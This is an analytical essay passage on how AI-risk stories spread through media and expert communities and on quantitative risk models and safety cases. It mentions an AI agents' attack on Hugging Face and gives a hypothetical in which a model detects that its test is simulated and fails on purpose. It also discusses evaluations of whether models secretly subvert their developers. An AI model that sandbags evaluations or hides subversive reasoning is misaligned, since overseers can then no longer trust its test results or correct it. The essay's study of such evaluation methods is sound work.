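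The University of Warwick (2018) publicized the finding with the claim that it "explains why our world looks increasingly threatening". An experiment with 154 people and two topics can't explain that. The university acted like one of Kasperson and colleagues' stations by amplifying its own result, although their list of stations doesn't include universities.

The chains suggest why a list of premises might not survive retelling. After the first couple of conversations, each piece of information about triclosan had about a 20% chance of disappearing at every retelling, regardless of its kind. If four premises disappear independently at that rate, all four survive one retelling 41% of the time (0.8⁴) and three retellings 7% of the time (0.8¹²). An argument that loses a premise no longer supports its conclusion, and one that loses an "if" becomes an unconditional prediction. The drug company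 story, by contrast, can lose the company, the dates and the twelve countries and still be about machines taking over.

This extrapolates from a chemical to a very different subject, and online readers, unlike the people in the chains, can follow a link to the original. Other features of a message also help it spread. Vos, Sutton and colleagues (2018) found that people passed on social media messages about the Zika virus more often when the messages described how severe the threat was, but also when they described effective ways to respond. Stories of AI takeover usually describe a severe threat but offer readers little they could do about it.

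### What the news covers

Counts of articles only partly support the common criticism that news coverage of AI focuses too much on extinction. The Freethink opinion essay *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, for example, argues that dystopian accounts have far outweighed utopian ones and that the public gets "the science-fiction version".

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o to find the harms each one described. They found 16,312 articles, from 27 countries, that mentioned at least one harm. An article could count in several categories of harm.

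| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal, such as breaches of privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images of children | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Extinction and loss of control appeared in about one in fourteen articles about harm, far less often than jobs and fakes. Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risks somewhat more than those on the left (9.1% compared with 6.8%).

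The figures are rough. Paywalls and dead links kept about three-quarters of the selected articles out of the sample, and when the researchers checked 1,060 of the model's classifications by hand, about 15% were plainly wrong. The counts also treat every article alike, regardless of how many people read it. A few frightening articles could reach more people than thousands of dull ones, so a count of what journalists write is a poor guide to what readers remember.

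However, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that news coverage used more language of danger and warning after ChatGPT's release than before. News stories also more often mentioned "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without explaining what they were. This resembles the transmission chains, where the tone outlasted the content. But journalists may also have stopped explaining these terms because they thought readers now knew what they meant.

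Worry about losing control of AI was growing in the press well before ChatGPT, so neither of the two vivid accounts from 2025 can have started the trend. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites a 2017 analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* articles, which found this worry growing even though coverage was optimistic overall.

*AI 2027* and the book both drew detailed reviews and rebuttals, but it is unclear how much of this attention was due to their storytelling. *AI 2027* also had a lead author with a good forecasting record and a popular blogger to rewrite it, and two of the best-known people in the field wrote the book. Sales and visitor numbers cannot separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of telling a story. A fairer test would give similar audiences the same authors' argument with or without the story, and count how many people passed each version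 on.

### Communities and money

Ideas about AI risk also spread through particular groups. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the online forum LessWrong as one of many "hubs" for discussing very powerful AI. Another is Nous Research, which calls itself "The AI Accelerator Company" and belongs to a network that favors faster AI development. Kuran and Sunstein note that a cascade can stay within a small group, such as a core of activists, so a separate cascade could occur in each hub.

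The works discussed so far show how closely connected one of these groups is. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland were three of the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report, and gave three of the highest estimates. Soares later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other two co-wrote *AI 2027*. Treating the reviews, the book and the story as independent warnings counts these people twice.

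Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and suggested names for the concerned side of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. A grantmaker that worries about AI can therefore help a list of premises spread, much as a good story does. But Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have been trying to produce agreement, because it also funded the superforecasters, who were much less worried than Carlsmith, and ran the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered with their very low forecast.

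Companies may have a simpler motive. The title of Matteo Wong's 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, "AI Doomerism is a Decoy", expresses a common suspicion (cited in *Views on AI aren't binary*, 2023). A company could gain in several ways by calling its products dangerous. Investors may conclude that anything so dangerous must be powerful, strict rules may burden smaller rivals more, and talk of the distant future may distract from harm the company is doing now. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against such distraction in individual readers, but they didn't study legislators.

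In the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen concludes from existing research that industry sources tend to lead coverage of AI and that journalists often take their claims at face value. If so, companies could get exaggerated claims of danger into the news, as well as exaggerated promises.

A motive to exaggerate AI risk isn't evidence that a company is lying, and AI companies also have strong reasons to play the danger down, since frightened governments may ban their products. A researcher could test for exaggeration by comparing executives' public statements with internal documents, and by checking whether their warnings get stronger when they are raising money and weaker when a costly law is under discussion. Another test is whether people with no financial stake in AI give similar warnings. Many do,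 including some of the academics among Carlsmith's reviewers, though their estimates vary enormously.

### Dramatic stories on the other side

Optimists tell vivid stories too. In one, AI cures diseases and makes everyone rich. In another, the United States slows down, China doesn't, and a hostile government ends up with the most powerful technology in history. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) draw on millions of news articles and social media posts and 57 interviews with people who work on AI. They identify whether to slow down or speed up as one of three main debates about AI, and warn that people tend to fall back on familiar framings, which makes it hard to promote a nuanced position.

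The story about China has at least four premises: China would keep going if the United States slowed down, it would then take the lead, the lead would be decisive, and the result would be worse than the danger of going faster. Like the takeover story, it can persuade someone who has never considered the premises separately. It can also spread because it is easy to retell and because companies that a slowdown would affect have an interest in repeating it. None of this makes the story false, and China may well keep going.

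Both sides also benefit when journalists treat AI as unstoppable. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found more uncertainty and tension in the coverage than simple hype, but also a recurring assumption of "open-ended technological inevitability". That assumption leaves out the possibility that people decide not to build the technology, and someone who accepts it will find it easier to believe that neither an AI race nor an AI takeover can be stopped.

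Other dramatic accounts are about the people who warn about AI. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, one speaker argued that doom talk resembles a new religion, another that it comes from male status anxiety, and two that fiction has conditioned the public to fear AI. By contrast, six speakers argued that complacency and denial hold back safety work.

The comparison with religion may be partly accurate as sociology. *Existential Conversations* cites earlier research that found implicitly religious themes in some of LessWrong's thought experiments. But a community can resemble a religion and still be right that alignment is hard, so the resemblance isn't a reason to lower any of Carlsmith's six probabilities. Calling people cultists can also start a reputational cascade. A researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to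 laugh at her, and a colleague who shares her worry may do the same. Researchers in AI safety groups who doubt the danger may also keep quiet for fear of ridicule.

### When alarm follows events

An alternative to these mechanisms is that alarming accounts spread because alarming things happen and experts have good reasons for concern. Communities that repeat warnings are sometimes right. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites research in which online communities documented safety failures and psychological distress well before developers or regulators acknowledged them. However, those users had seen the harm they described, while warnings of an AI takeover concern an event nobody has seen.

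An increase in warnings after ChatGPT's release would fit this explanation, since people had just learned that AI was more capable than they thought. It would also fit a cascade, because Kuran and Sunstein expect a striking event to set one off. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 raises the same difficulty. Allaham and colleagues' sample ends almost two years before the attack, but even a sharp rise in coverage afterward wouldn't show which explanation is right. The kind of coverage that rose, and how long the rise lasted, would be more useful evidence.

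| What to compare | If evidence drives the spread | If a cascade drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that gain attention after an incident | Mainly those the incident supports, such as agents escaping from tests | Also unrelated ones, such as extinction by engineered virus |
| Equally serious incidents, one vivid and one dull | Similar coverage | Much more coverage of the vivid one |
| An alarm that turns out to be false | Concern falls back | Concern persists |
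| Experts' anonymous and public opinions | Both change together | Public opinions change more, if reputation is the cause |

The last comparison wouldn't detect an informational cascade, because people in a cascade sincerely believe what they repeat. To detect one, a researcher could ask experts for an estimate and their reasons before showing them anyone else's, then ask where they first came across each reason. If most of them trace their estimate to the same two or three authors, much of their agreement comes from those authors. It would also be hard to judge which incidents are equally serious, since supporters of Soares and supporters of Carlsmith would disagree about what a small incident implies.

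Both explanations could easily be true of the same period. A real break-in might justify more concern about companies' control over their agents, and coverage of it might then raise concern about superintelligence more than the break-in justified.

### How much agreement is worth

If a story, frightening or comforting, would spread just as far whether it was true or false, its popularity is no evidence either way. Popularity can still affect how much a reader should learn from the number of people who agree, because people who got their opinion from one another add less evidence than people who reached it separately.

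The size of this effect is often surprising. Suppose n people are equally good at estimating something, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. Their average is then only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

people whose errors are independent. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, the answer is about 5. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 2, and adding another thousand experts would hardly change it.

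A reader who learns that a hundred worried experts all belong to one community should therefore move her estimate of the risk back toward what it would have been without them, whether that is high or low. She shouldn't treat their agreement as evidence against the risk, and she can still judge their arguments, because the experts' ties to each other don't make those arguments better or worse.

The same discount applies to skeptics. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report worked alone at first, but their published medians date from after a team discussion, so they aren't independent estimates. Many of the eleven skeptics in the adversarial collaboration assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and if that assumption is wrong, it could have misled everyone who shared it. Skeptics are also hard to count fairly. Swoboda and colleagues observe that they have mostly written blog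 posts, opinion pieces and social media posts, so counting academic papers overstates agreement.

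## Premises under attack in formal risk models and safety cases

Engineers who assess aircraft and nuclear plants write down their reasoning in a form that lets other people attack one part at a time, because the number of experts who favor a design can't settle whether it is safe. A quantitative risk model splits a danger into factors, puts a number on each and calculates the expected harm. A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. AI researchers have recently borrowed both methods.

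### A ransomware attack in numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models of attackers who use AI. AI companies now mostly check whether a system has reached some level of dangerous ability, and SaferAI, the organization behind the project, wants them to estimate the risk directly.

The team started with combinations of attacker, target and method. They favored kinds of attack that have been common in the past, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. In the scenario they studied most closely, a moderately skilled gang breaks into a small company through a flaw in software that faces the internet, steals its data, locks its files and demands payment. The expected damage per year is

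number of gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues split the chance of success further, into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of 14 things attackers do, such as getting into a network, moving through it and sending out stolen data. They assume a gang has to complete every step in the model, so they multiply conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith does. The table shows the calculation with five steps and invented numbers.

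| | Almost no AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of completing each of five steps | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $78 million | $290 million |

The number of gangs, their attempts, the chance of completing each step and the damage all rise by a fifth or less, but the total almost quadruples. Adding a premise to Carlsmith's argument can only lower the final probability, but in this model the number of gangs and the damage in dollars have no upper limit, so slightly exaggerated guesses can also compound into a total that is far too high.

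A critic who rejects only the extra gangs can change 120 back to 100 and get $242 million. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing their numbers will let experts find exactly where they disagree, much as Carlsmith hoped when he numbered his premises.

### Experts and benchmarks

The team based its estimates for a world without AI on records of past attacks and had an expert review each model. They estimated what AI adds using two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real security flaws). They asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that an AI system could solve a particular task and every easier one, then estimate how likely a gang using it would be to complete a given step.

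The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert judged the ransomware model's ten factors at five levels of AI ability, making 50 judgments. Each judgment consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and answered again.

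To calculate the total, a computer repeatedly picks one expert and draws a value for every factor from that expert's answers. This keeps each person's views together, unlike the survey in which a health economist mixed different people's answers to Carlsmith's questions.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 100%. The task also seems to have confused some of them. One expert put a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

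For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. When they tried this on the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the model's did, in places more than ten times larger. Two sets of estimates can therefore agree closely on most of the parts and still give very different totals.

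The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This count is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because Murray and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help. They also found no consistent tendency for AI to help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, which is more informative because their choice of scenarios didn't guarantee that result. They advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

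The way Murray and colleagues multiply the steps can also lose information about a shared cause. They ask experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded, and argue that this is enough because every step is necessary. It is enough if completing one step shows that the gang completed all the earlier ones, but otherwise the estimate can be wrong. In the earlier example of six safeguards in a country that may be careless, conditioning only on the previous safeguard gives 18.5%, while the correct answer is 27%. Murray and colleagues reply that the benchmark score reflects some of what the steps have in common. But no AI benchmark measures how poor a company's security is, and poor security makes every step easier.

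### From catastrophe to permanent loss

SaferAI's models stop at a sum of money. An argument about existential catastrophe has to go further, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, try to spell out how much further. They distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can't recover, and a loss of human influence that nobody can reverse. A disaster leads to one of these only through a chain roughly like this one:

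1. AI creates a hazard that has effects in the real world.
2. The effects spread widely.
3. Attempts to stop them fail.
4. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilization.
5. Survivors can't preserve or rebuild what matters.

Each link needs its own argument. Evidence that an AI system can break into a power grid doesn't show that the damage would spread to other countries, and a worldwide blackout wouldn't show that people could never restore power. The drug company story contains no argument for this last link, only the statement that people never regain control.

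The authors express the point in a formula. Let C be a catastrophe caused by AI, E any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q the chance of avoiding all three if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

The last term covers permanent outcomes that happen without a catastrophe, such as people gradually handing decisions to machines until they can't take them back. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the chance of avoiding a permanent outcome after one is 95%, and the chance of a permanent outcome without one is 2%. The total risk is 0.5% (10% × 5%) plus 2%, or 2.5%, so someone who considered only catastrophes would miss four-fifths of it.

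The formula does not assume independence, but it is easy to misapply by splitting Q carelessly. If people have a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three permanent outcomes, multiplying the figures gives a 73% chance of avoiding them all, but the right answer could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how far the outcomes overlap.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own, and they reject a single formula that multiplies an AI system's capability, autonomy and access. A terrorist could do great harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy, so low autonomy shouldn't cancel the risk. This objection seems right, but without estimates or such a formula, the framework gives little indication of how likely any outcome is, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both accept all of it.

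The link they consider most in need of argument is also the hardest to test. They point out that a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't prove it never will. No incident or experiment can confirm permanence directly, so people have to judge it from theory. That may be one reason the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed so widely about whether humanity would permanently lose power.

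### How one defeater brings down a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough. A safety case contains claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Here is a tiny invented one:

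- Top claim: releasing this AI model won't lead to more cyberattacks on hospitals.
- Claim 1: the model can't carry out such an attack alone. Evidence: it failed in 50 out of 50 simulations.
- Claim 2: the model doesn't help amateurs carry one out. Evidence: 40 amateurs who used it did no better than 40 who used a search engine.
- Argument: extra attacks would have to come from the model acting alone or from amateurs it helps, so if both claims are true, the top claim is true.

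A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, or the link between a claim and its evidence. For example, a reviewer might object that the model had only ten minutes for each simulation. If the company gives the model ten hours and it still fails every time, the company has answered the objection.

A second reviewer then reads the logs and finds that the model had identified the hospitals as simulated and failed on purpose. The 50 failures therefore no longer show what it can do in a real attack. The top claim depends on both claims, and Claim 1 has no other evidence, so the top claim is now unsupported even though nobody has questioned the trial with amateurs. The model may still be harmless, but the company can't use this safety case to show that.

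*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the top claim as unsupported until the team has either refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. If the model had failed on purpose in only one simulation, the company might reasonably accept that doubt and record it. But someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and a company that wants to release a product has an incentive to be lenient.

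Safety cases reverse the burden of proof in Carlsmith's argument. Refuting one of his premises weakens the case for danger, while refuting a necessary claim in a safety case weakens the case for safety. Soares asked for something similar, an argument in which survival requires several things at once. A long safety case is fragile, like any long conjunctive argument, although a false claim in it won't always lead to an accident.

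### Writing a case against your own system

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe. A British Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official inquiry found that the case had missed serious dangers, and that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. We can't tell from one accident how common this is, but it shows that a safety case can have the right structure and still be nearly worthless.

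The usual reply is that a good safety case includes the reasons for doubt, known as defeaters, and that someone other than its author should search for them. Researchers have tried to make that search more systematic. Gohar (2025) sorted defeaters into seven broad categories in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, so that reviewers wouldn't have to start from nothing each time. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) write in *Defeater Cards* that engineers still describe defeaters inconsistently and find them hard to review. They propose a standard card for recording each one, and report that the cards exposed hidden assumptions and gaps in reasoning in two case studies from different fields.

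These case studies are decent evidence that careful readers can find flaws in structured arguments, but weaker evidence that the structure helped, because they can't show how many flaws the same readers would have found in ordinary prose. Researchers could run a better test by planting ten known flaws in a safety case and randomly giving reviewers either a diagram or a plain text with the same content. They should count false alarms as well as flaws found, since a reviewer could find all ten by objecting to everything. To test Leveson's suggestion, they could also tell half of each group to argue that the system is unsafe.

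### OpenAI's proposal

Definitions of safety cases usually concern the decision to deploy a system. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI applied the idea earlier, during training. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star". It doubted that cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

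A Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜 ("OpenAI publishes safety rules for AI training"), describes how OpenAI wants to review safety cases. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent report with a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

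The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's criticism, because one person's job is to argue the other side. How well it works will depend on who that person is. A colleague who hopes to join the next project may raise only objections that the training team can easily answer. The number of training runs that dissent reports have delayed or changed would be better evidence that the process works than the existence of the reports.

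By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases, and its new requirements were slowing down releases. It had also signed agreements with four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will examine:

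1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Splitting the question this way lets Apollo report a clear failure on one claim even if the others look good. But the claims aren't independent. If claim 4 is false, a model could plan subversion without anyone noticing, so a lack of observed attempts would be much weaker evidence for claims 2 and 3. A reader of Apollo's results should probably look at claim 4 first.

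Apollo plans to state which questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give them the same access as employees.

### Gaps that are hard to see

The argument in the hospital case covers extra attacks by the model alone or by amateurs, but leaves out skilled criminals, who could use the model to attack more hospitals in the same time. The top claim could therefore be false even if both supporting claims are true. Neither reviewer mentioned this gap. People who saw a shortened list of reasons why a car won't start made a similar mistake, and a neat diagram with evidence under every box may make such gaps harder to notice. The rule that every defeater must be resolved doesn't help here, because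 it covers only defeaters that somebody has thought of.

An argument's structure can also steer attention toward whatever is easiest to measure. Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks with consistent scores and tasks they could rank by difficulty, which ruled out most of the two dozen or so they considered. One of their nine scenarios is about phishing, where an attacker tricks someone by email, but neither of the two benchmarks they chose tests how well AI can deceive people. The estimates for that scenario therefore depend on how well AI solves technical hacking tasks, a limitation the team acknowledges. They also count all harm in dollars, so the total doesn't show how many people an attack on a power station might kill.

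Error bars don't necessarily reveal these problems. The five experts simulated by Claude disagreed with one another less than the nine human experts did. But all five sets of answers came from the same language model, which could easily have made the same mistake five times, so their narrower range isn't necessarily a sign of better knowledge.
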